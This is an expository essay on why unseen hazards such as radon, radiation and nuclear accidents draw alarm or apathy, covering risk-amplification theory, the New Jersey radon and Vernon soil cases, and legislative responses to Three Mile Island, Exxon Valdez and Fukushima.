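Worry about one hazard may reduce worry about another. Weber describes an experiment in which Argentine farmers made decisions about a hypothetical farm and rated their worries from 0 to 10. When the researchers added a forecast of bad weather, the farmers worried more about the climate and less about politics, although nothing political had changed. Farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with a correlation of about −0.5. Weber calls this a finite pool of worry. The ratings may partly reflect how people use a scale when a new item makes the old ones look minor, but the result is consistent with hazards competing for attention.

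She also found that people often stop after taking one precaution. Farmers who were concerned about climate change in the early 1990s might change how they farmed, change how they priced their crops or lobby for government intervention, but they hardly ever did more than one of these. Private precautions might then reduce demand for regulation among people who take the hazard seriously. A less psychological explanation for stopping at one is that a farmer who has already protected the business in one way has less to gain from a second precaution.

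Timmons and colleagues tested the effect of attention more directly in an Irish experiment. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency had commissioned them to measure public concern about the electromagnetic fields from phones and masts. They note that there is no scientific evidence that these fields harm health and that levels in public places are far below the recommended limits. They suspected that earlier surveys had exaggerated concern by revealing their topic to respondents.

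The researchers randomly assigned 800 adults to three groups. The instructions mentioned electromagnetic fields for one group, carbon monoxide for another, and only environmental risks in general for the third. Participants then divided an imaginary government budget of €100 million among four hazards, which always included electromagnetic fields. Afterwards, they rated seven hazards from 1 to 7 on four questions: how likely they were to be exposed to harmful levels, how severe the effects would be, how bad the hazard made them feel, and how often they thought or talked about it in daily life.

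Mentioning electromagnetic fields raised their average share of the budget from 18.6% to 21.6%. Mentioning carbon monoxide had no detectable effect on its share, perhaps because people already knew about it. Carbon monoxide is also invisible and odourless, so whether people can sense the agent doesn't explain the difference.

The experiment also separates perceived risk from support for government action. Participants rated the effects of carbon monoxide as far more severe than those of electromagnetic fields (5.99 versus 4.20), but the shares they gave the two hazards differed only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. They may have been judging the policies as well as the dangers, since the task showed an example policy beside each hazard.

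According to the paper's abstract, how often people thought about a hazard best predicted both their budget choices and the precautions they took. The detailed results, which cover only electromagnetic fields, support this for precautions but not for the budget. Perceived severity and negative feelings were the strongest predictors of how much money people gave, and how often they thought about the hazard predicted it less strongly once the analysis included all four ratings. This fits psychologist Lennart Sjöberg's finding, reported by Skotnes and colleagues, that demand for reducing a risk depends more on how bad the consequences would be than on how risky people think the hazard is.

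How often people thought about electromagnetic fields in everyday life was the best predictor of whether they took steps to limit their own exposure. Only about one in ten took such steps, so the estimate is imprecise, and taking precautions may itself keep the hazard in mind. On average, people rated how often they thought about the fields at 2.12 out of 7, far below their ratings of likelihood and severity. People can therefore report moderate concern about a hazard they rarely think about.

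The random assignment is better evidence for the effect of salience than the correlations are. A few words in the instructions changed how much public money people spent on a hazard with no known health effects. Officials who rely on such surveys could mistake attention that the survey created for a standing public demand. A serious hazard that nobody mentions could also be neglected, because people who would fund it if prompted may never think to request it.

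### How a warning grows or fades

Whether people attend to an unseen hazard also depends on how others pass on the warning. Kasperson and colleagues took the word "amplification" from communications theory, where it covers both strengthening and weakening a signal. In their framework, the process starts with an event, such as an accident, a discovery of pollution or a report of exposure. Information about the event then passes through what they call stations, including scientists, agencies, news media, campaign groups and circles of friends.

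"The Social Amplification of Risk" suggests that people respond to information about a hazard in seven steps. They filter the information, because they can attend to only a fraction of it, and work out what it means. They draw inferences from it, often by mental shortcuts such as availability. They then attach values to it, discuss it with their peers, form an intention to tolerate the risk or act against it, and finally act or accept it. Their response has further effects, such as lost sales, political pressure or new regulations. Others notice these effects and respond in turn, so the consequences can spread well beyond the people the event directly affected.

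How people respond to a hazard depends partly on how much information they receive about it, how disputed and dramatic that information is, and what it symbolises. The effect of dispute is the least obvious. Kasperson and colleagues expect arguments between experts to increase concern among people who already fear the hazard. People who do not already fear it might treat the same arguments as a reason to wait.

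*The social amplification/attenuation of risk framework* (Renn, 2011) applies that framework to climate change, where a warning could fade even if nobody is dishonest or denies the science. A scientist might report a small change in a long series of measurements, with a margin of error. *Unrecognized, concealed, or forgotten* (Lyytimäki, Assmuth and Hildén, 2011) observes that news favours dramatic, fast-moving and tangible subjects over long-term and abstract ones, so an editor might pass over the report. A reader who sees it might mention it to friends who have never discussed the subject, and the conversation might then move on.

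Experts can be the first to select which dangers get attention. In 1984, when the US EPA assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain, the public was anxious about contaminated food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on those two routes, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. Kasperson and colleagues recount that politicians, journalists and the public therefore heard about the cancer risk from food and water but not from air.

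Their examples of hazards that attract too little concern include radon, aflatoxins (carcinogens that mould can produce in peanut butter), smoking, and driving without a seat belt. Cigarettes and unfastened seat belts are visible, so people can also neglect tangible hazards.

### Hidden hazards

In *Hidden Hazards* (1991), Roger and Jeanne Kasperson distinguished five types of neglected danger. Global elusive hazards, such as climate change, build up slowly, cross borders and do diffuse harm after long delays. Marginal hazards fall on people at the edges of a society, where the majority does not notice them. Ideological hazards stay hidden because a society's values lead it to play down the harm or exaggerate the benefits. Amplification-driven hazards do much of their damage through people's reactions, which conventional risk assessments leave out. Value-threatening hazards change institutions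 and ways of life faster than a society can adapt.

Intangibility is central only to the global elusive type. Migrant farm workers can feel a chemical that burns their skin, but a better instrument would do little to bring it to the attention of people who never meet those workers. The types also overlap. Climate change is globally elusive, but it may do its worst harm to poor communities with little political influence, and many societies associate the fuels that cause it with prosperity. Better measurements would help with the elusiveness but do little about the communities' lack of influence or the fuels' association with prosperity.

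Officials can overlook a hazard even when information about it is public. Lyytimäki and colleagues note that an authority responsible for consumer safety may ignore evidence of ecological damage because it considers such damage someone else's responsibility. They also describe how political interest in an issue can fade before scientists finish studying it carefully. In such cases, the public may have been concerned enough to support a rule but lost interest before one could be adopted.

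### Can the framework predict a response?

The main objection to the amplification framework is that, like other conditional accounts, it can fit almost any response after the event. Zinn and Taylor-Gooby conclude that the model has "weak predictive ability". Kasperson and colleagues had left the matter open in 1988, when they presented the framework as a first step towards a theory. In *The social amplification of risk framework*, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) report the reply that a framework can be useful without predicting anything, because it can organise data on public perceptions and help design better risk communication.

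That is a fair defence of the framework as a checklist for researchers, but the framework doesn't help predict whether intangibility will weaken the response to the next hazard.

Critics whom Skotnes and colleagues cite also object that the framework treats expert estimates as the "real" risk and public views as departures from it. Kasperson and colleagues expressly deny that there is a true risk and a distorted one. Yet they describe the public's low interest in radon as "attenuation" because the hazard is well documented and significant, which compares public concern with expert opinion. That comparison is reasonable for radon, where the evidence is strong. It is much harder to make for a new hazard whose size experts dispute, because nobody can then say whether the public is worrying too much or too little.

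Some of the framework's claims can be tested. *Social amplification of risk*, a study of 128 hazard events, found that the amount of amplification was systematically related to characteristics of the risks and events, which suggests that the process is not arbitrary. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes a test over time, in which Frewer, Miles and Marsh found that the perceived risk of genetically modified food rose with media coverage and appeared to subside as coverage declined. People's opinion of the food's benefits, however, stayed lower for at least a year after the first reports.

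## Why does radiation cause alarm in one setting and apathy in another?

People cannot sense radiation at everyday doses, whether it comes from a reactor, an X-ray machine or the ground, so invisibility alone cannot explain why they fear it in one place and ignore it in another. In New Jersey in 1986, most residents did little about the radon seeping into their houses, while thousands protested against a plan to bring soil that gave off the same gas to Vernon, a rural township in the north of the state.

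### Radon at home

Americans learned about high radon levels in houses because an engineer named Stanley Watras set off the radiation alarm at the Limerick nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1984. Abate, in *Radon Research Typifies Challenges Facing Risk Assessment*, recounts that safety officials found no leak at the plant and traced the radiation to Watras's home by taking readings there. Pennsylvania then warned New Jersey that the same rock formation ran under its northern counties. According to *New Jersey Radon Program, 1991* (1991), officials estimated that radon could affect 1.6 million of the state's homes.

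*Placing Risk Between Panic and Apathy* (Russell, 1988) reported that perhaps a third of homes in northern New Jersey had enough radon for the EPA to recommend repairs. Federal estimates at the time attributed between 5,000 and 20,000 lung cancer deaths a year nationwide to radon. Yet *Public Response to the Risk from Geological Radon* (Sandman, Weinstein and Klotz, 1987), which analysed a 1986 survey of 800 residents, found that apathy was the most common response. Peter Sandman, a risk communication researcher at Rutgers University, told Russell that most people knew about radon and understood the risk but were not inclined to do anything about it.

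Optimism may explain some of this. In *Optimistic biases in public perceptions of the risk from radon*, Weinstein, Klotz and Sandman (1988) studied a random sample of 657 New Jersey homeowners and another 141 who had already tested their homes. Those who had not tested tended to believe that they were at less risk than their neighbours. Many of them could be right, because a few houses with very high readings pull the average above the level in most houses. Better evidence of bias is that the homeowners also interpreted ambiguous clues about their own radon levels in their own favour.

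People who had tested for radon estimated the probability of illness fairly accurately. In both groups, however, fewer than half of those who knew that radon can cause lung cancer admitted that an illness caused by radon would be serious for them. The others may have been avoiding an unpleasant thought or picturing something milder than cancer. It is very unlikely that they had considered lung cancer and judged it not to be serious.

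*Promoting Remedial Response to the Risk of Radon* (1989) examines the 141 who had tested. They had all found more than 4 picocuries per litre, the level at which the EPA recommends action, and had asked the state for a second test. By WHO's figures, that level (148 becquerels per cubic metre) would raise the risk of lung cancer by about 24%. In July 1986, only 19% had begun or finished work to reduce the radon, although 74% had basement readings at or above the EPA's level. Another 43% planned to act. Only 13% thought their radon was riskier than smoking a pack of cigarettes a day, but by the EPA's figures it was for 35%.

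These people were well informed, averaging 85% on a quiz about radon, but those who knew more were no better at matching their response to their readings. Their distress was also almost unrelated to the readings, with correlations of 0.10 for basement levels and 0.02 for first-floor levels. People whose readings were ten times the recommended limit were no more likely to plan repairs than people just above it.

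"Apathy" may be too harsh a word for this group. They most often delayed because they were unsure which repair would work. When the researchers contacted 123 of them again in 1988, most had taken some action, and those with higher readings were more likely to have done so. But these people had tested early, sought confirmation and volunteered for a survey, so they were probably more concerned than the average homeowner.

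Radon testing remained uncommon for decades. *Factors Associated with Residential Radon Testing Intentions*, a 2009 conference paper, reports that 8–15% of people had tested or considered testing. According to Health Canada (2022), more than 90% of Canadian households had not tested.

*Promoting Remedial Response to the Risk of Radon* suggests that people underestimate the risk from radon because they cannot sense it, have no villain to blame and cannot identify its victims. The events at Vernon make the lack of a villain seem the most important of these reasons.

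### The Vernon dispute

Early in the twentieth century, factories in Essex County, New Jersey, used radium and dumped the waste nearby. Builders later put houses on the contaminated ground. *Warwick Against the Radon Dump successful campaign was 30 years ago* (Gavan, 2016) reports that by 1986 the state had dug up 10,000 cubic yards of soil from the yards of nine homes. Thousands of drums of this soil stood around houses in Montclair. The state Department of Environmental Protection planned to blend the soil with clean earth and put it in an abandoned quarry near Vernon. State experts considered the risk insignificant.

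On the night of June 18, 1986, the head of the department called a local assemblyman to say he would recommend Vernon the next day. He relied on an emergency order the governor had signed in 1983 under a wartime law, which let the department avoid a public hearing. Legislators held their own hearing in September. According to the New Jersey Assembly Environmental Quality Committee's *Public Hearing* (1986), residents had learned by then that the consultants chose the site from 1954 maps and discovered only when they visited it that a state highway ran through the middle. One resident testified that the consultants had considered no health concerns except vehicle accidents and indoor fumes.

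About 3,000 people attended a public meeting and 10,000 joined a rally, according to Caron Chess, a Rutgers researcher whom Russell quotes. Protesters demonstrated at the governor's mansion and trained in civil disobedience. The township's lawyer explained that the courts allowed the state to store the drums in Vernon because opponents had not proved it was dangerous. Legislators from both parties responded with five bills to restrict storage or disposal of the soil. The neighbouring town of Warwick and its county, both in New York, also sued. The state dropped the plan shortly before Thanksgiving. Because the protests, lawsuits and bills overlapped, it is hard to tell which was decisive.

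Residents had several motives. James Ofper, who led a citizens' group, told the New Jersey Assembly Environmental Quality Committee that the main concern was the water supply, because the site lay over an important aquifer. He said many people also feared for their health, while others saw no immediate danger to themselves but were angry at how the department had behaved. A county official mentioned property values and the area's income from skiing. Most of the speakers were politicians, lawyers and organisers, so their testimony cannot show how common each motive was.

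One of the bills would have classified the soil as hazardous waste "regardless of whether it poses a threat to human health". Its sponsor wanted to close a legal loophole and take the question away from the courts. People could support such a rule without believing the soil was dangerous.

### What explains the difference?

*Restoring a neighborhood* describes a third case, the Essex County neighbourhoods where the soil came from. Some 750 homes there stood on ground with up to 2,000 times the normal concentration of radium. Residents became alarmed in 1984, after regulators acted and people learned of high indoor radon readings.

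| | Natural radon in homes | Soil for Vernon | Soil under Essex County homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could people sense the radiation? | No | No | No |
| When would cancer appear? | After years or decades | After years or decades | After years or decades |
| Where did the radium come from? | Rock and soil | Factory waste | Factory waste |
| Whom could people blame? | Nobody | The state, for its choice of site | Those who dumped the waste |
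| Was there a plan to oppose? | No | Yes | No, but there was waste to remove |
| Who would pay for a remedy? | Mostly the householder | The state | Federal and state governments |
| How did people respond? | Mostly with apathy | With mass protest | With alarm |

The Vernon case disproves the idea that invisible radiation always frightens people or always leaves them unmoved. It cannot show which of the other differences mattered, because they all changed together. Sandman attributed the difference in reaction to blame. He called the natural gas "God's radon" and contrasted it with a landfill that an easily identified villain seemed to be forcing on a community. The Essex County case partly supports this, because people there were alarmed about radon in their own homes without any proposed dump to oppose. But their contamination was also extreme, and regulators had told them about it.

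Officials also acted differently in the two places. In Clinton, New Jersey, where high levels of natural radon were found in 1986, state officials agreed with residents that the danger was potentially serious and worked with them successfully. In Vernon, the same officials considered the risk negligible and did not involve residents in the decision, which Chess thought helped cause the revolt. The Clinton case also suggests that people will sometimes deal with radon even when no one is to blame for it.

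The two responses are also hard to compare because they are different kinds of behaviour. Researchers measured apathy about natural radon by asking whether people had tested or repaired their homes, which takes effort and possibly a good deal of money. They judged alarm in Vernon by attendance at protests. A resident could refuse to pay for a new ventilation system and still spend an evening opposing a dump without being inconsistent. Chess said that the protesters were potentially at higher risk from natural radon at home, and that most had very likely not tested for it. She did not claim to have counted how many had tested, but her inference was reasonable.

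Concern about house prices could explain both alarm and apathy. In interviews for *Promoting Remedial Response to the Risk of Radon*, people who discussed their radon readings described hostile neighbours who feared that values would fall "if word got out". The same fear would give an owner reason to keep quiet about radon in the basement but protest against a nearby dump.

Uncertainty also favoured leaving things as they were in each case. A homeowner who had not tested could hope that the radon was in somebody else's house, whereas everyone agreed that the soil contained radium. The assemblyman who received the telephone call defended his bill by saying, "When you walk in the dark, you walk slowly." Such caution meant keeping the soil out of Vernon but leaving the radon in the house. People who prefer the existing state of affairs when they are unsure could therefore resist one hazard and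 tolerate another that they understood equally poorly.

### X-rays and nuclear waste

Other sources of radiation produce similar contrasts. In the surveys of 30 hazards, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power much higher for risk than experts did, and X-rays much lower. A patient usually agrees to an X-ray and may get a useful diagnosis from it, whereas people near a nuclear waste site may have had no say in it and received no benefit from it.

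Opposition to waste sites can last for decades. In 1987, the US Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site for permanently storing the country's spent reactor fuel. Nevada fought the decision, and the Obama administration later abandoned the project.

Part of the anger in Vernon may have had little to do with radiation. Some protesters did exploit the fear of it with the chant "Hell, no, we won't glow," but communities also resist waste that they can see and smell. The lawyer for Vernon's county told the New Jersey Assembly Environmental Quality Committee that the county had probably spent about $750,000 on studies and litigation over its own solid waste, including a dispute about where to put it. Opponents in Vernon also feared that accepting this soil would attract more waste to the region, a worry that would apply to an ordinary landfill too.

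### Why governments rarely regulate basements

Even a frightened public would have had trouble getting a law against natural radon in existing houses. Pollution rules usually stop one party from harming another. With radon, the owner who would have to obey the rule is often the person it would protect, and there is no polluter to pay for repairs. Levels also vary from house to house, so inspectors would need access to millions of homes to find the dangerous ones, and each of those may need a different repair.

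The EPA had no legal authority over indoor radon in 1988, when Russell wrote, and its limit of 4 picocuries per litre is still a recommendation. States have more power and tend to use it when a house is built or sold. Illinois and Minnesota, for example, require sellers to tell buyers about any radon test results they know of, but do not require testing. From May 1991, New Jersey required anyone who tested for radon or reduced it as a business to apply for certification and meet the state's requirements.

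European governments have a stronger duty to act. The 2013 Euratom directive, which sets the European Union's basic safety standards for radiation, requires each member state to adopt a radon plan and a national reference level no higher than 300 becquerels per cubic metre. For private homes, however, governments mainly have to encourage owners to measure and reduce the gas. Health Canada's *Radon action guide for provinces and territories* reports that the directive led to many changes in national laws. In Canada, the provinces hold most of the power over buildings. They have made some changes to building codes but passed very little legislation specifically about radon.

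Programmes that only give advice also need money. In April 2025, American state programmes still depended on federal grants for education, testing and repairs, according to the IEA Radon Reporter (2025), a trade newsletter. A government could therefore weaken its response to radon considerably by cutting this funding, without changing any safety limits.

Privacy and property rights do not fully explain this restraint, because governments installed ventilation and radiation shielding in the contaminated homes of Essex County. The EPA (1989) also decided to excavate about 41,000 cubic yards of the most contaminated soil in Montclair and West Orange. Natural radon can harm the lungs in the same way, but householders usually have to pay for the remedy themselves. One likely reason is scale, since treating 750 homes costs far less than treating a large share of 1.6 million. Another is that the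 EPA could treat the factory waste as a hazardous site under Superfund, the federal clean-up programme, but had no comparable power over gas from natural rock.

### Did officials act without public demand?

New Jersey's officials acted on radon before most residents showed much interest in it. The legislature provided $4.2 million for research and public information, and the state offered free second tests to people with high readings. Its later campaigns drew a modest response. *New Jersey Radon Program, 1991* reports that a mailing to almost half a million homes drew about 40,000 inquiries, a response rate of roughly 8%. A leaflet sent with about two million energy bills produced just over 1,000 telephone calls.

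A newspaper article in 1985 did, however, prompt many worried residents to call the state, and officials began planning their programme later that year. The calls may have helped persuade legislators that radon deserved some funding, but they are weak evidence of demand for regulation, because people who ask about a test are not necessarily asking for a law.

Officials were also slow to warn people about radon, partly because they expected too much alarm. Radiation and cancer had frightened the public before, so the state set up a telephone line and sent speakers on request, but at first did not send information directly to homes in the areas at risk. The belief that people always panic about radiation may therefore have helped keep the public indifferent to radon.

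The EPA's wider priorities followed public concern more closely than expert judgements of risk. In a study published in 1987, about 75 of the agency's career officials ranked 31 environmental problems by risk. Russell reports that they ranked radon and indoor air pollution relatively high, while opinion polls found only low to medium public concern. They ranked hazardous waste relatively low, but public concern about it was high and the agency made it a high priority. Congress largely dictated the agency's programme, so specialists who knew about a neglected risk could not freely move money to it.

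Some scientists thought the government was doing too much about radon. The Cato Institute's *Radon Today* objected that the EPA's estimates relied heavily on data from uranium miners, who had also breathed other harmful substances. This was a reasonable criticism at the time, but later studies of people exposed at home, including a pooled analysis of 13 European studies in 2005, also found that radon increased the risk of lung cancer.

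Radon is equally invisible in Canada and the United States, but Harrison and Hoberg (1991), in *Setting the Environmental Agenda in Canada and the United States*, found that it reached the American regulatory agenda in 1986 and had not become a significant issue for Canadian regulators by mid-1990. They concluded that scientific discoveries were necessary but not sufficient to put such a hazard on the agenda. It also took policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time and influence in promoting an issue, and each country's institutions affected how much they could achieve.

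Canadian officials were willing to regulate other unseen causes of cancer. In 1988, Canada banned the pesticide alachlor, which had a projected lifetime cancer risk of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. American estimates from the same period attributed between 1 in 400 and 1 in 100 of all deaths to radon. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different countries and methods, but radon appears to have been the larger risk. A government could ban the sale of alachlor, but it would have had to deal with radon in each basement separately.

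## When does an accident with invisible harm change the law?

Radon kills people one at a time, so legislators never have a disaster to respond to. A nuclear accident gives them one, even if nobody can see the harm. Researchers disagree about whether such an accident is enough to change the law. Psychologists who study risk perception argue that an accident can have enormous consequences without killing anyone, if people take it as a warning. The political scientist Thomas Birkland argues that obvious damage influences legislators more. The usual test cases are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989.

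### Accidents as warnings

Some analysts assume that the social cost of an accident is proportional to *N*^α, where *N* is the number of deaths and α is greater than 1. If α is 1.2, for example, one accident that kills 100 people is as bad as about 250 accidents that each kill one. Slovic and colleagues thought that no formula based only on deaths could work, because Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time and still transformed the nuclear industry. They proposed that people also respond to an accident's signal potential, which is how strongly they see it as a warning that similar or worse accidents may follow.

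In the first test, 21 women with a median age of 37 rated ten imaginary accidents. Five involved familiar processes: a bus skidding on ice (27 deaths), a dam collapse (40), two jumbo jets colliding on a runway (600), a severe flood (2,700) and a meteorite hitting a stadium (4,000). The other five suggested that something was wrong with a product or technology: a reactor meltdown that released radiation only inside the plant (1 death), botulism in a well-known brand of food (2), steering failure in a new model of car (3), a mysterious illness among genetic engineering workers (10) and a jet engine that fell off during take-off (300).

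The familiar accidents killed 7,367 people in total and the others 316. The women's ratings of grief and suffering closely followed the number of deaths. But the number of deaths was unrelated to how worried the women expected to be, how many people they thought should hear about the accident, or how much effort they wanted to go into preventing another. Those ratings depended more on how much the accident revealed about the hazard.

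The result is less clear than it looks, because the accidents also differed in how preventable they were. A carmaker can redesign a steering system, but nobody can do much about meteorites. Signal potential is also different from invisibility. An engine falling off a plane is visible, but it is alarming because other planes have the same engine.

The second study is more relevant to intangibility. Seventy-eight students rated 30 hazards on how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning to society. Across the hazards, this rating, called signal potential, had a correlation of 0.58 with dread risk, 0.71 with unknown risk, and 0.92 with the two combined. Squared, these correlations mean that dread risk accounted for about 34% of the variation between hazards, unknown risk for 50%, and both together for 85%. The two factors made nearly separate contributions, since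 their individual shares add up to almost exactly the combined share.

Unknown risk poorly predicted how risky people think a hazard is, but it was the better predictor of how they interpret an accident. People may tolerate a technology they do not understand until its first small failure, then treat that failure as evidence that nobody has the technology under control.

The correlations are probably higher than they would be for a more ordinary list of hazards. Slovic and colleagues chose hazards from all four corners of their map, from nuclear reactors and microwave ovens to dams and bicycles, and this spread the scores widely and kept the two factors from overlapping. Signal potential also correlated at 0.94 with the overall seriousness of an accident, so the students may have treated the two questions as nearly the same. The researchers did not ask the students whether the law should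 change.

### Accidents as political opportunities

Political scientists call such an accident a focusing event, meaning one that is sudden, uncommon and harmful, and that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to the publisher's summary, outrage over the "highly visible damage" from the Exxon Valdez ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. Three Mile Island, with its "intangible effects", had less effect, and it happened when the politics of nuclear power were already deeply polarised.

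In his 2005 lecture *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland restated his model, in which attention to a disaster depends on media coverage, deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, how many people mobilise to discuss it, and their attitudes towards existing policy. He also compared testimony at congressional hearings from witnesses who discussed a specific disaster with testimony from those who did not. On earthquakes, relief was the most common subject among witnesses who discussed a specific event, while the national programme for reducing earthquake damage was the most common among the others. On hurricanes, relief was the most common subject in both groups.

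The comparison shows why attention in Congress is an imperfect measure of willingness to regulate. After a disaster, many people can come to hearings because they want money for rebuilding, with no interest in new rules. Hearings are better evidence of salience. To judge willingness to regulate, researchers have to look separately at what Congress and the agencies did afterward.

The explanation for the response to Three Mile Island also combines two causes, intangible effects and a polarised debate, and either alone could have weakened the response. Supporters of nuclear power could say that the containment building had held and nobody had died, while opponents could say that the operators had lost control of a reactor. There was less room for such disagreement after the Exxon Valdez spill, because few people could defend an oil-covered beach.

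### What happened at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, a failure stopped the pumps that sent water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, but instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed. No gauge showed whether water covered the core. Unable to perceive the danger, the operators believed the system was too full and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

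The roughly two million people in the surrounding area received an average dose of about 1 millirem. A chest X-ray delivers about 6 millirem, and natural sources in the area deliver 100 to 125 a year. The collective dose was about 2,000 person-rem, or 20 person-sieverts. If each person-sievert causes 0.05 fatal cancers, as is commonly assumed, the accident would eventually kill about one person, in a population where several hundred thousand would die of cancer anyway.

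No health survey could detect an effect that small. According to the American Nuclear Society, a professional body for nuclear scientists and engineers, Pennsylvania kept a register of more than 30,000 people who had lived within five miles of the plant and found no unusual health trends in 18 years. The society reports that psychological stress was the only detectable effect. Wikipedia's *Three Mile Island accident* notes that some studies found a significant rise in cancer nearby, although a causal link is difficult to prove.

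Television crews still had plenty to film. The plant had enormous cooling towers, and more than 100,000 people left the area after the governor advised pregnant women and young children near the plant to go. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier. But unlike the pictures from Alaska, the crews' pictures showed people's alarm rather than the damage itself.

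| | Three Mile Island | Exxon Valdez |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | A ruined reactor, with no clear effect on health | Oil along 1,300 miles of shore and large numbers of dead seabirds |
| Images | Cooling towers and departing families | Blackened beaches and dying birds |
| Organised groups beforehand | A national anti-nuclear movement and a powerful industry | Environmental and fishing groups, and an oil industry that had resisted stricter rules |
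| New statutes | Amendments in a budget act after 15 months, and a later research act | The Oil Pollution Act after 17 months |
| Agency rules | Sweeping changes to plant design, training and inspection | Rules for tankers and spill plans, mostly to carry out the act |
| Clean-up cost | About $1 billion | More than $2 billion |
| Costs for the rest of the industry | Modifications to existing reactors and delays to new ones | Double hulls, response plans and greater liability |

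### Did Congress really do less?

Congress changed nuclear law after Three Mile Island slightly sooner than it changed oil law after the Exxon Valdez. The nuclear changes were part of *Public Law 96-295* (1980), which authorised the budget of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Shapar (1980), the commission's legal director, explained them to its staff in *Public Law 96-295, the NRC's FY 1980 Authorization Act*.

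The act raised the maximum civil fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000 and removed a cap of $125,000 on the total for any 30 days. A company that broke a rule 50 times in a month could now owe up to $5 million, compared with at most $125,000 before. Congress also created criminal penalties for people at construction and supply firms who knowingly broke the rules in ways that could seriously weaken a reactor's basic components. Operators had to tell the NRC immediately about any accident that might release too much radioactive material, and the agency had to set up a direct voice link to every plant.

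These were substantial changes, but Congress left the most contentious matters largely to the NRC. It told the commission to limit how many people could live around new reactors, regardless of the reactors' safety features, but set no deadline for the rule and exempted applications filed by October 1, 1979. It also wanted states to have emergency plans, but did not require the NRC to refuse a licence or close a plant if a state lacked an adequate one. Congress kept this flexibility in a later authorisation act, which let the NRC license a reactor without a federally approved state or local plan if another plan gave reasonable assurance of safety.

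Some of the act also had little to do with the accident. Several years earlier, the commission had proposed the new powers to keep security information secret, and other sections covered sabotage and the dumping of nuclear waste at sea. In December 1980, Congress also passed *Public Law 96-567* (1980), which set up a research programme on reactor safety, partly to identify the training and staffing that operators needed to perform reliably in an emergency.

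The Oil Pollution Act did more to change who paid for what. It required new tankers to have double hulls, phased out most single-hulled ones, raised the limits on shipowners' liability, and provided up to $1 billion per spill from a fund financed by a tax on oil. So Birkland's contrast holds, but the difference is between a major reform and a moderate one.

Visibility may not explain even that difference. The NRC already had broad authority over reactor safety and could order most of the changes it wanted without a new statute. Shapar noted that the sections on siting and emergency plans were broadly consistent with work the agency was already doing. No agency could have rewritten shipowners' liability or created a tax-financed fund without Congress. If an invisible hazard has a strong regulator and a visible one does not, the visible hazard will produce more legislation after an accident,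 even if legislators are equally concerned about both.

### The response outside Congress

The NRC changed its rules on fire protection, piping, backup water supplies, automatic shutdown, operator training and staffing. It opened an operations centre staffed around the clock and required plants to hold emergency drills several times a year. It also put at least two inspectors at every plant, expanding a programme begun in 1977. The industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

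In its *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, the NRC states that the accident affected nuclear regulation more than any other single event. The NRC has an interest in showing that it learned from an accident it failed to prevent, but outside evidence supports the general point. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed the modifications that the NRC was ordering at existing plants and reported that the practice had caused concern within the NRC. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* concludes that the accident forced officials and companies to develop very strict safety standards and did not undermine the industry.

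In a more dramatic account, Slovic and colleagues attribute stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and higher construction costs to the accident, and argue that these consequences were far greater than the cost of repairs and clean-up. But American utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. The accident made reactors an even worse investment, and it is hard to say how many of the later cancellations would have happened anyway.

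Most of the disagreement comes from treating statutes, agency rules and industry costs as one outcome. Birkland was explaining what happens in Congress, where Three Mile Island had less effect than the oil spill. The signal theory concerns public alarm and its wider consequences, which were very large after Three Mile Island even though the accident did so little physical harm. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* argues only that a death toll cannot predict an accident's impact on society, which is compatible with Birkland's view of Congress.

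They would still disagree about whether an accident without visible damage can lead to a major statute. Three Mile Island cannot settle this, because it combined intangible harm, a polarised debate and a strong regulator, and their effects can't be separated.

### Fukushima

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant suggests that an accident can change the law even when its harm is invisible. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami cut off the plant's power, and three reactors melted down. The earthquake and tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people. The radiation caused no illness that UN scientists could detect among the public, though many evacuees, especially old and sick people, died from the hardship of leaving. But the accident was far more visible than Three Mile Island, because explosions destroyed reactor buildings on live television and about 150,000 people left their homes.

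Germany responded with a law, although no German had suffered any harm. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors only months earlier. Within days of the accident, it ordered the oldest ones to shut down, and on June 30 the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close the rest by 2022. Merkel described the accident as almost exactly what Slovic and colleagues call a signal, telling parliament it had shown that even a high-technology country like Japan could not control the risks of nuclear power with certainty.

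Other governments kept their reactors after the same accident. Britain's chief nuclear inspector saw no reason to curtail operations at its plants, and the government went ahead with plans for new ones. In the United States, the NRC ordered plants to install backup equipment and better gauges for the water in spent fuel pools. Congress added a short instruction to a spending act, requiring plants to reassess their exposure to earthquakes and floods. As after Three Mile Island, the NRC made most of the changes and Congress acted through a budget measure.

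Since the harm was equally remote from all three countries, its visibility cannot explain why only Germany decided to give up nuclear power. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement, a Green party that had already served in government, and experience with a phase-out law passed in 2002. Merkel also faced a state election in Baden-Württemberg, which her party lost to a coalition led by the Greens two weeks after the accident. Her government could largely return to a policy its opponents had already worked out. Britain and the United States also had critics of nuclear power, but no comparable party or recent law.

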